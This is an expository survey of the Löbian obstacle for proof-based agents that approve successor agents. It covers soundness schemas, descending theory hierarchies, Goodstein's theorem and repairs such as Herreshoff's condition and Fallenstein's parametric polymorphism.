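Doubt can even lead an agent to strengthen itself. With L = 100, an agent that starts with the weak prover gains by switching to the strong one, from about 94.8 to 98. An agent that must prove its successor's soundness schema never approves a move to a stronger theory, however large the gain would be.

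### Whether relying on a theory is already trusting it

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, another LessWrong post, objects that the agent already has the belief its approval proof seems to lack. An agent that acts on what it proves in T must take T to be sound, or it would have no reason to act on its proofs. The post calls this a metalogical belief, meaning a belief about the logic that isn't a statement within it. An agent that expects the conclusions of its own T-proofs to hold in the world should expect the same of T-proofs from any other source. So it can leave the proving to subordinates with more computing power and be satisfied with the outcome.

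The post compares the missing soundness proof to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone can't justify our expectations about the world. Nor can logic guarantee that symbols match what they describe. A chess program whose rules omit castling may follow those rules perfectly and still reach wrong conclusions about a game. On this view, an agent has to start with soundness as a hypothesis, test it in its environment and adapt when it fails.

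This is a fair account of how an agent might come to rely on a theory of chess or bridges, but the Löbian obstacle arises even when the theory is flawless. A designer can fix a chess program that lacks the rule for castling by adding the rule, but extending T to T+1 doesn't remove the obstacle, because T+1 can't prove itself sound either.

In the comments, Abram Demski wrote that if the metalogical belief becomes an axiom, the resulting system trusts T but not itself. An agent using this system can trust agents that use T, but not agents that share its metalogical belief. Demski also pointed out that adding a belief about T alone does not make the system inconsistent, contrary to the post's claim about any such expanded system.

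The author replied that the successor only has to produce valid proofs in T, and only the parent needs to believe that T is sound. But if we add that belief as an axiom, the parent reasons in T+1 and its successor in T, so the parent has again built a successor weaker than itself.

The author didn't want to write it down. According to the replies, the agent's reasoning stays the same, and we only stop requiring it to prove that its logic fits the world. Demski asked how such a belief could help. If the agent merely carries it "in its back pocket", the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft seem to work as before. The reply distinguishes what an agent relies on when it acts from what it can state and use as a premise. An agent relies on PA each time it acts on a theorem of PA. But to approve a successor that uses PA, it needs the premise "if PA proves that an act is acceptable, then the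 act is acceptable", and it can't get that premise by acting on individual theorems.

The agent also cannot adopt the premise for its own theory. Fallenstein and Soares give their agents an axiom that lets them trust future versions of themselves that use the same proof system, then show that this reasonable-looking axiom is too powerful. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief. In S4 and S5, whatever the agent knows is true, and in KD45, which describes belief, the agent never believes a contradiction. These logics also include counterparts of the three conditions used to prove Löb's theorem, and they become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences that refer to its own knowledge or beliefs. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of the logics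 it criticises. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

The agent can rely on T in a weaker way without contradiction, by following a rule that lets it conclude φ once it has established that T proves φ. If T is sound, this rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves "T proves φ", φ has a proof in T. The rule is enough for an assistant like Weaver's, but to approve a successor that will act on proofs it hasn't found yet, the agent still needs the schema's conditional statements.

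*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a similar rule for a procedure that estimates quantities from inconclusive arguments. Given an argument that there is an argument for X being large, the procedure would raise its estimate of X before anyone found the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply here, and the paper considers it plausible that such a procedure could trust itself in this sense.

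The post is therefore right about assistants that deliver proofs, but it doesn't explain how a proof-based agent could approve a successor that acts alone. Demski later wrote in the thread that he had been too stubborn in insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. A designer can choose another definition. For example, the agent could accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T, without first proving that such proofs have true conclusions. A designer with good reasons to believe T sound could defend this rule, and the agent could then build a successor as strong as itself. But the agent couldn't check the rule for itself, and the rule wouldn't cover a successor whose theory differed from T by even a single axiom.

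## What weakening costs and where it can stop

If an agent can approve only successors with weaker theories, each generation proves less than the one before, and the number of generations is finite. We can work out both effects fairly exactly.

### The levels above T

Adding soundness schemas one at a time gives T+1, T+2 and so on. Combining the axioms of every T+n gives the theory T+ω. The labels are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. ω comes directly after all of 0, 1, 2, …, and ω+1 comes directly after ω. A proof has finitely many lines, so each proof in T+ω uses only axioms of some T+n, and T+ω is therefore sound if T is. T+ω proves the soundness schema for every T+n, but by Löb's theorem it doesn't prove its own. Adding that schema gives T+(ω+1), and we can continue to T+ω·2, T+ω² and beyond, as long as a program can still list the axioms.

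If T is sound, an agent at level α can prove the soundness schema only for the levels below α, whose schemas are among its axioms. A theory at level α or higher contains all of T+α, so a proof that it is sound would also show that T+α is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. Each successor therefore has a smaller ordinal than its parent, and because ordinals can't decrease forever, every chain of successors ends.

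At finite levels this is counting down. An agent that starts at PA+52 and replaces itself once a week is down to PA after a year. At infinite levels it has more freedom. An agent at ω·2 has to drop to some ω+n or lower. If it picks n = 1,000,000, a million more steps bring the chain to ω, and the next step has to go to a finite number. If that number is a billion, the chain reaches T after a billion more steps. The agent could have picked larger numbers at both points, but each had to be finite.

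An agent that uses T+ω and ranks its options by what it can prove about them has no best level to drop to. It can prove every T+n sound, but T+(n+1) always proves more than T+n.

A designer can put off the point where the agent runs out of levels by giving it many to start with. If PA is sound, so is PA plus a billion levels, and few machines will replace themselves a billion times. But if the agent drops levels for no good reason, starting with more only delays the loss. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warn about an agent that reasons in PA+2 and can see its own code. It can't approve its future self, which also reasons in PA+2, so it rewrites itself to use PA+1. The new version has the same problem and drops to PA. The agent has then lost two levels without improving anything.

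### A theorem that PA+1 proves and PA does not

The 2013 draft gives an example of what the last of these steps loses, but leaves it unverified. The example uses sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. One starts with 4, which is 2² in powers of 2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The 2s stay because only the base changes. If an exponent is at least as large as the base, we write it with powers of the base too. The next numbers are 60 and 83. Goodstein allowed the base to grow by any amount at each step. According to *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), Kirby and Paris later concentrated on the weaker form used here, in which the base grows by 1.

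The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 also reaches 0, but only after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence from any starting number reaches 0.

To prove this, we replace the base in each term with ω:

| Term | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| 4 | ω^ω |
| 26 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
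| 60 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Although the numbers grow, the ordinals shrink, because changing the base doesn't change the ordinal and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the sequence has to reach 0.

The ordinals in this argument all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can carry out induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, and *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) notes that PA can prove this result about itself. PA can't carry out induction all the way up to ε₀. Induction up to a fixed ordinal is enough for any one starting number, so PA proves that this sequence reaches 0. No single ordinal below ε₀ is enough for all starting numbers, and PA doesn't prove the general theorem.

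PA+1 does prove Goodstein's theorem. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA proves the statement "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0". PA+1 adds the axiom "for every m, if PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0, then it does reach 0", and the theorem follows. This agrees with an older, more general result by Kreisel and Lévy that the soundness schema for PA yields induction up to ε₀.

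The second step needs the version of the schema with a number variable, here m. A schema that covered only complete sentences would be too weak, because each of its instances follows in PA from at most one true sentence of the form "PA does not prove φ". The length of a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting number, grows faster than any function that PA can prove is defined for every input, and adding true sentences of this form to PA doesn't change that.

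Goodstein's theorem is also closely related to soundness. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) considers Goodstein sequences whose bases follow any simple (primitive recursive) rule. Over PA, the claim that they all reach 0 is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. 1-consistency means that whenever PA proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number does. An agent that steps down from PA+1 to PA loses a theorem about numbers that is equivalent to this part of PA's soundness.

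A practical use for this theorem is hard to find, because no machine will ever finish the sequence from 4. But losing the theorem could matter to an agent that has to approve programs. For example, a program might read a number from a user, run the Goodstein sequence from that number and then stop. The PA agent can prove that the program stops for any specific number, but it can't prove in advance that the program stops for every number.

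### Smaller steps below PA

There are levels below PA, and the steps down to them can be much smaller. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, and a finite part of PA keeps only finitely many of them. Like ZFC, PA proves the soundness schema for each of its finite parts, including the version with a number variable.

This works because PA can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. Complexity here means roughly how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in a formula. For each n, PA has a truth formula that is correct for formulas with at most n alternations, and with it PA can carry out the usual soundness argument for any finite part. (A proof may pass through formulas that are more complex than its axioms and conclusion, so logicians first rewrite the proof to keep the complexity within a known limit.)

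A PA agent could therefore approve a successor that keeps every induction axiom with up to a million alternations. Ordinary mathematical proofs rarely need more than a handful of alternations, so this successor would hardly ever need the axioms it lacks. It could then approve a successor with slightly less induction than itself, and this could continue for about a million generations.

These later approvals cover less than the first one. A finite part of PA can't prove the complete soundness schema for a smaller part, at least if the smaller part contains some basic arithmetic. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) recalls Kreisel and Lévy's theorem that adding the complete schema for primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker theory, produces PA. But a finite part can prove the schema for statements up to some limit of complexity. That is enough for the agent's action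 criterion, because statements of the form "if the successor takes action a, then G or D" all have about the same complexity. The number of generations is still finite, but the agent loses very little in each.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

The agent would stop weakening itself early if it reached a theory that could prove its own soundness. The logician Dan Willard found theories that come close. They prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for theories with enough arithmetic. The theorem doesn't apply to Willard's theories because they lack some of that arithmetic.

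A theory of this kind can verify that 3 × 5 = 15, but it doesn't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product. This limits how large a number the theory can prove to exist. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives 2^1024, which has 309 digits. Line 5 of Löb's proof says that if there is a proof of L, then there is also a proof that L is provable. The second proof is longer than the first, and the number that encodes it is far larger. A theory that can't prove that such numbers exist can't prove line 5.

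Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, describes how much arithmetic these theories can keep. Some of them prove that addition is total, but not that multiplication is. They can prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of proof that breaks the negation of a statement into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Others don't even prove that every number has a next number, and some of these can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, which may use earlier theorems as lemmas. Willard credits Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris with showing that natural theories can't prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs if they prove that every number has a next number.

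The proof of consistency is one line long, because each theory has an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. An inconsistent theory could have the same axiom, so the proof is no evidence of consistency. Willard has to prove the theory consistent in a stronger theory. The agent gains the ability to use its own consistency as a premise.

This premise may be enough for the original registers. If the axiom is that no statement and its negation both have proofs, a parent that uses the theory can conclude that a successor with the same theory will not write 3 and 5, or any other wrong pair.

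For goals that a calculation can't settle, the successor could still act on a false theorem that leads to no contradiction. To rule this out, the parent would need the soundness schema, and Willard's theories can't prove every instance of their own schema, for the same reason that applies to Rosser's provability formula. The agent has also given up much more than Goodstein's theorem, since it can no longer prove that any two whole numbers have a product.

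### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge and belief

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* blocks Löb's proof at the same line without weakening the arithmetic. In a logic of knowledge, line 5 becomes an instance of positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows φ also knows that it knows φ. Ahrenbach's two logics omit this principle for knowledge and belief, but keep the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that it never believes a contradiction. They also link belief to knowledge more loosely. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. In the second, it believes φ only if it doesn't know that it fails to know φ.

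The agent in these logics knows, for every φ, that if it knows φ, then φ is true. This seems to be the self-trust we are looking for, but it is still too strong for an agent that can form sentences about its own knowledge. Let D be the sentence "I do not know D".

1. If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and so the agent would not know D.
2. The agent therefore doesn't know D.
3. This is what D asserts, so the logic proves D.
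4. The agent knows everything that the logic proves, so it knows D, which contradicts line 2.

This is the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. It doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they are consistent only if the agent can't form D, and Ahrenbach argues that human-like agents can form such sentences. The paradox doesn't affect the logics' principles about belief, but these require only that the agent's beliefs never contradict each other, not that they be true.

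Ahrenbach doesn't discuss successors, but the truth principle applies to every agent, so a parent would know that whatever its successor knows is true. However, the parent learns from the successor's code only what the successor will act on, which is theorems of T′. The parent would have to know that these theorems are true before it could count them as knowledge. The designer also can't remove positive introspection from a prover that uses PA, because PA proves "if PA proves φ, then PA proves that PA proves φ".

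### Artemov's case-by-case consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks the agent needn't give up anything, because PA already proves its own consistency. He argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that the usual formula ¬□⊥ is stronger than what David Hilbert meant by consistency, which was that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction. Every actual derivation has an ordinary number, but "for every x" in PA can't be restricted to ordinary numbers, because PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which have additional, infinitely large elements. In some of these models, an infinitely large element counts as a "proof" of 0 = 1. On this view, PA's failure to exclude such elements has no bearing on actual derivations.

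Artemov replaces the single formula with a selector proof, which consists of a program that takes any number d and produces a PA proof that d doesn't encode a derivation of 0 = 1, together with one PA proof that the program always succeeds. Given a derivation, the program finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas and picks the truth formula for that limit. It then shows line by line that everything in the derivation is true, so 0 = 1, which is false, can't be one of the lines.

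The standard objection is that PA can prove that d is not a derivation of 0 = 1 without any insight into its own reliability. Weaver gives a short argument for this, which goes back to Solomon Feferman. If d is not such a derivation, PA can prove this by calculation. If d is one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that d is not such a derivation. The argument would work equally well if PA were inconsistent.

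According to Gadsby, if a calculation can decide whether a number has some property, then PA proves "for every number, PA proves that it has the property" exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "is not a derivation of 0 = 1", the second statement amounts to "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivial to prove. Gadsby leaves open whether Artemov's notion of consistency is the right one.

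Artemov answers that the program behind the short argument is contrived and doesn't count, because a selector proof has to come from a genuine argument for consistency. He adds that the orthodox view depends on a similar judgement, since its defenders dismiss Rosser's consistency formula even though PA proves it. This is a reasonable reply on behalf of Hilbert's programme, but it doesn't help the agent because, as Artemov emphasises, selector proofs add no theorems to PA. For each particular d, the agent could already prove that d isn't a derivation of 0 = 1.

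To approve a successor, the agent needs a statement about all the proofs the successor might find. Going from "PA proves each case" to "all cases hold" requires the same axiom of PA+1 that we used for Goodstein's theorem. Gadsby shows that PA can take this step without the axiom only if the proofs of all the cases can be carried out in a single finite part of PA. This condition fails for Goodstein's theorem, because larger starting numbers need more induction, and for Artemov's program, because more complex derivations need more complex truth formulas.

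Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI. His conclusion holds for a machine that verifies each derivation after finding it, but Löb's theorem never prevented that. His method also can't justify a move to a stronger theory. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA can't prove, even case by case, the consistency of PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

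### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver's paper containing the short argument also proposes a way for an agent to act on case-by-case knowledge. Weaver adds a predicate, "is assertible", to a theory S. A sentence is meant to be assertible when we have a perfect rational justification for it. Under the axioms, if A holds then A is assertible, and if every case of a general statement is assertible then so is the general statement. Another axiom makes all the main axioms assertible.

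Weaver leaves out the converse principle, "if A is assertible, then A", because a justification of A might depend on that principle and so be circular. Adding it would also make the theory inconsistent, as we can show with a sentence equivalent to the statement that it isn't assertible. He also leaves out the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so the theory doesn't prove that every sentence either is or isn't assertible. Adding that law would let the theory prove that a contradiction is assertible.

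With these omissions, the extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof replaces truth with assertibility in the soundness argument, which PA can't state for truth. The axioms are assertible and the rules preserve assertibility, so every line of every proof is assertible.

The agent then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which the sentence "A is assertible" permits any action that A would permit. This makes up for some of what the agent loses by weakening. PA proves that it proves each case of Goodstein's theorem. The extended theory can therefore prove that each case is assertible, and then that the whole theorem is assertible. An agent that uses this theory can act on Goodstein's theorem without first moving to PA+1.

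The rule is safe if S is sound, because the extended theory then never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. For example, S could be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent if PA is, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so an agent with the box rule could take any action that a proof of 0 = 1 would permit.

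Approving a successor's acts is harder. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that its action leads to G or D. The parent knows this from the code, so it can prove that if it builds the successor, "G or D" will be assertible. But it can't prove that if it builds the successor, G or D will hold. The box rule doesn't fill this gap because it requires the whole conditional to be assertible, and the parent knows only that the conclusion will be assertible if the condition holds.

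A parent with a looser criterion, which accepts an action if it makes "G or D" assertible, can approve this successor. But if the successor has the looser criterion too, the parent can prove only that "G or D" will be assertibly assertible. Each generation adds another layer of assertibility. A parent that accepts a hundred layers can approve a successor that accepts ninety-nine, and the chain ends after a hundred successors. The agents all reason in the same theory and lose no theorems, but each successor has a stricter criterion than its parent.

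Weaver makes the chain endless by using constants without definite values for the numbers of layers. Each constant is one less than the last, and none reaches zero. He admits this is a nonstandard solution, and thinks the problem as currently posed is unlikely to have a standard one.

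## Building successors as strong as their parent

The chains of successors described so far, except the one built on Weaver's nonstandard constants, all end because each successor reasons at a lower level than its parent and the levels run out. A sequence of theories with no last member would avoid this. If T₀ proved the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ proved it for T₂, and so on forever, an agent that reasons in T₀ could build a successor that reasons in T₁, and no later generation would run out of theories. The obvious sequence of this kind is inconsistent, and each way of repairing it has a drawback for the agent.

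### Why the obvious sequence collapses

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a sequence in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. They call such a sequence a waterfall. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, which reports work by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, shows that this definition works, although it looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next without end. We can write down all the theories at once with the self-reference trick that gave us Löb's sentence L, and the nth theories of any two sequences that satisfy the definition have the same theorems.

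This uniqueness makes every theory in the sequence inconsistent. If we drop T₀ and renumber the rest, the theories T₁, T₂, T₃, … satisfy the same definition, so they must match the original sequence. T₀ and T₁ therefore have the same theorems, and PA can prove this. T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, so it also proves its own, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later theory.

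For this sequence, we can show directly that proofs shift from each theory to the next. Let C be the claim that, for every n, Tₙ and Tₙ₊₁ have the same theorems.

1. Suppose PA proves C. Then every Tₙ proves C, because every Tₙ contains PA.
2. For each φ, Tₙ has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". By C, Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₂ prove the same things, so Tₙ also proves "if Tₙ₊₂ proves φ, then φ".
3. That is an axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ does. The same substitution in reverse shows that Tₙ₊₁ proves everything Tₙ does. So C holds.
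4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, which means it proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Requiring less, for example that each theory prove only that the next is consistent, doesn't help. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, record a theorem that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved in answer to a question of Haim Gaifman's. It implies that if PA proves the general statement that every Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent, then the theories are not consistent.

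To see why, let E be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and reason in PA with E added. Some Tₙ is consistent. It proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves E. Since Tₙ also contains PA, it contains everything PA plus E proves, so PA plus E is consistent too. PA plus E has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes E, and since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

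Truth predicates have the same problem. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a later online post, considers an infinite sequence of truth predicates, each of which can apply to sentences that use later ones. A theory with such a predicate can prove that most of the next theory's axioms and rules are sound, and the post notes that this construction implies the obvious waterfall.

### Herreshoff's condition

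The theorem applies only if PA can prove that all the links hold at once. An agent needs just one link at a time, and Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes use of this. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

**If ψ(n), then if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.**

ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular n, this can be checked by calculation. If ZF is consistent, PA therefore proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so each Tₙ can meet its condition and prove the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. PA does not prove "ψ(n) for every n", because that is the statement that ZF is consistent.

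A parent that reasons in T₀ can now complete line 3 of the approval proof for a successor that reasons in T₁. It only has to check beforehand that 0 doesn't encode a contradiction in ZF. The successor does the same with the number 1 when it builds an agent that reasons in T₂.

Tₙ₊₁ is still strictly weaker than Tₙ, as it must be if Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁'s soundness schema. But every theory in the sequence contains PA+k for every k, which limits how much strength can be lost. Each theory contains PA and proves the soundness schema for the next theory, which also contains PA, so each contains PA+1. Each therefore proves the schema for a theory that contains PA+1, so each contains PA+2, and so on. The agent's descendants can still prove Goodstein's theorem after any number of generations.

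It isn't obvious that these theories are consistent. The proof supposes that ZF is inconsistent and looks at the first number where ψ fails.

1. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZF.
2. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false. The extra axioms of Tₙ then add nothing, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. ψ(n − 1) is true, so Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is PA+n.
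4. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent, whatever n is. So T₀ is consistent.

In this imaginary case the sequence has a bottom, and the agent is counting down as before. ZF can carry out the whole argument, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

If T₀ really is inconsistent, ZF can verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF is then inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would also prove that, which would make T₀ inconsistent. T₁ is therefore consistent too, and the same argument applies to every later theory.

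The logician Albert Visser found a very similar sequence. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, the nth theory reduces to a weak base theory if any number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

### The false belief

Herreshoff's repair makes the agent believe something false. To derive this false belief, we add the axiom "ψ(m) for every m" to each Tₙ and call the result Sₙ. If Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that ψ fails for some m. Since ψ(n) holds in Sₙ, we can infer there that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So ψ does fail for some m, which contradicts the new axiom. Sₙ therefore proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

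This time PA can prove that the pattern holds for all n at once, because the new axiom implies every ψ(n). The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay therefore applies, so every Sₙ is inconsistent. This means that every Tₙ proves that ψ fails for some number.

An agent that uses one of these theories thus believes that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, even though it can prove of any specific number that the number doesn't. The theories are therefore consistent but not 1-consistent.

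The false belief is harmless in a bet with a deadline. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if one of the first trillion numbers encodes a contradiction. The agent can check them all and decline the ticket. If the ticket has no deadline, the agent can prove that the ticket will eventually pay out, and may pay $99 for it. The agent could also leave a wrong pair in the registers, as the earlier successor did because its axioms included "PA is inconsistent".

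A cleverer choice of ψ wouldn't help. A theory is 2-consistent if it doesn't contradict any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass this mechanical test". Łełyk and Walsh quote a result by Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

The proof again moves along the sequence by one place. Suppose such a sequence exists. Then the statement "From T₁ on, every theory proves the next one 2-consistent" is true, and it has the required form because it says that for every number there is a proof. T₀ is therefore consistent with it. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with the claim that such a sequence exists, with T₁ as its first member. A base theory that assumes such a sequence exists can formalize this reasoning and prove itself consistent,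 so by Gödel's second theorem the assumption is false.

Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and a theory that proves the soundness schema for another theory, in the version with a number variable, also proves that the other theory is 2-consistent. Therefore, no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the schema for the next. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences of 2-consistent theories that avoid this result, but the definitions of these sequences use conditions that no program can decide, so an agent that has to write its successor's code can't use them.

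### A sound sequence for prohibitions

The agent can avoid false beliefs by proving less about its successor. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes such a sequence, which came from joint work with Paul Christiano. Each theory Tₙ consists of PA and the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ψ(n) now means that n doesn't encode a contradiction in ZFC.

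The argument about the first failure of ψ shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound, because Tₙ adds to PA only a true claim about the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Logicians already knew that such a sequence exists, since this is the other part of the theorem by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay.

Consistency is enough when the goal is to prevent something. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the registers will never hold a wrong pair. If they did hold one at some time, PA could prove it by calculating what happens up to that time. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would prove this too and be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can conclude that the registers will never hold a wrong pair. The argument also covers Fallenstein's example, the goal "do not destroy the world", as long as a limited calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time.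 This is possible if the world is computable.

The argument doesn't cover "sooner or later the registers hold a right pair", because no calculation up to a fixed time would refute it. But it covers more than outright bans. Soares assumes the soundness schema for every formula, yet his approval proof uses only the instances for statements that an action is at least as good as the fallback. If a program can calculate both expected utilities to any accuracy, such a statement amounts to a prohibition, because it means that no calculation, however accurate, will show the action to be worse.

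These theories also get weaker along the sequence, because Tₙ can prove Tₙ₊₁ consistent but Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein measures how much this matters with proof-theoretic ordinals, which indicate how far a theory's induction reaches (ε₀ for PA). The ordinal never rises from one theory to the next and can't fall forever, so it eventually stops changing. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

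The ZFC condition is a strange basis for trust, since whether n encodes a contradiction in set theory has little to do with the successor. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) can refer to T₀ instead, so that each theory implies that the next is sound unless n encodes a contradiction in T₀. Instead of assuming that ZFC is consistent, this version can rely on the much weaker assumption that PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and the further theories we get by repeating this step are all consistent.

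### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives the parent and all its descendants exactly the same theory. It adds a constant κ to the language of PA. Like Weaver's constants, κ stands for a whole number that nobody specifies. The theory T(κ) consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

**If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.**

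For example, if κ is greater than 0 and T(κ) proves that a bridge will stand for κ years, then the bridge will stand for κ − 1 years. Because T(κ) refers to its own theorems, it would be inconsistent if the axiom asserted φ itself without any condition.

We can show by induction that T(κ) is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true because their condition fails, so all the theorems of T(κ) are true. Now suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, the axioms mean that the theorems are true when κ is k, which we have just supposed. The axioms are therefore true when κ is k + 1, and so are all the theorems.

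The agents need an action criterion that mentions κ. Let Safe(t, k) mean that nothing bad happens during the k steps that start at time t. An agent takes an action at time t only if T(κ) proves that the action leads to Safe(t, κ). Otherwise it does nothing, which is harmless. We again assume that each agent acts at most once, though that action may be building another agent. Suppose the parent can build a successor at time 0 that would act at time 1. The parent reasons as follows.

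1. If κ = 0, then Safe(0, κ), because there are no steps to cover.
2. Build → for every a, if Act(a), then T(κ) proves Act(a) → Safe(1, κ). (From the successor's code.)
3. If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves Act(a) → Safe(1, κ), then Act(a) → Safe(1, κ − 1). (An axiom of T(κ).)
4. Build → if κ > 0, then Safe(1, κ − 1). (From lines 2 and 3, and because doing nothing is harmless.)
5. Build → nothing bad happens during the step from time 0 to time 1.
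6. Build → Safe(0, κ). (From lines 1, 4 and 5.)

The parent's guarantee for the successor covers one step fewer than the successor's own guarantee, but the successor starts one step later, so the two end at the same time. Line 6 is what the parent's criterion requires. The successor can use the same proof for its own successor, with every time shifted one step later, so the chain never has to end.

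The approved action is safe forever. T(κ) is sound for every value of κ, so line 6 is true for every value, and nothing bad happens within any number of steps. The criterion also rejects an action that causes a disaster after a thousand steps, because Safe(0, κ) is then false for large values of κ and T(κ) can't prove it.

The agent itself can't draw this conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the axiom for ⊥ would then let T(κ) prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T(κ) would be inconsistent. As far as the agent can prove, κ may be 0, and the safety proof it has just acted on may not cover a single step. Although we can see that the proof works for every number, the agent has only a proof about κ, a single number it knows almost nothing about.

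T(κ) also adds no theorems about ordinary arithmetic. If a proof in T(κ) establishes a statement that doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout the proof makes every extra axiom start with "if 0 > 0". PA can prove all of these axioms, so it can prove the statement too. An agent that uses T(κ) therefore can't prove Goodstein's theorem, although all the descendants in Herreshoff's sequence can. A designer could get a stronger agent by starting from ZFC instead of PA, and the approval proof would work in the same way.

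According to a document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a related idea called model polymorphism went through peer review and appeared in Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 conference paper.

### Limits on the length of proofs

A real successor has limited memory, so its verifier might reject every proof longer than n characters. Critch writes □ₙφ for "T proves φ in n or fewer characters". Despite Löb's theorem, T can prove □ₙφ → φ for a particular n, because only finitely many texts are short enough and T can check them one by one. But with an alphabet of 50 characters and n = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts, so no parent could write down a proof that checks them all.

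Much shorter proofs exist. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák studied how long a proof in T must be to show that no proof in T of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. For a wide range of theories, the length of the shortest such proof lies between two fixed powers of n. Where the bounds are tightest, the length grows at most in proportion to n, and nearly that fast.

The parent needs this kind of proof for the registers. If the successor proved that 3 and 5 are a right pair, adding the short calculation that refutes that claim would produce a contradiction only slightly longer than the successor's proof. So the parent just has to show that T has no contradiction of that length.

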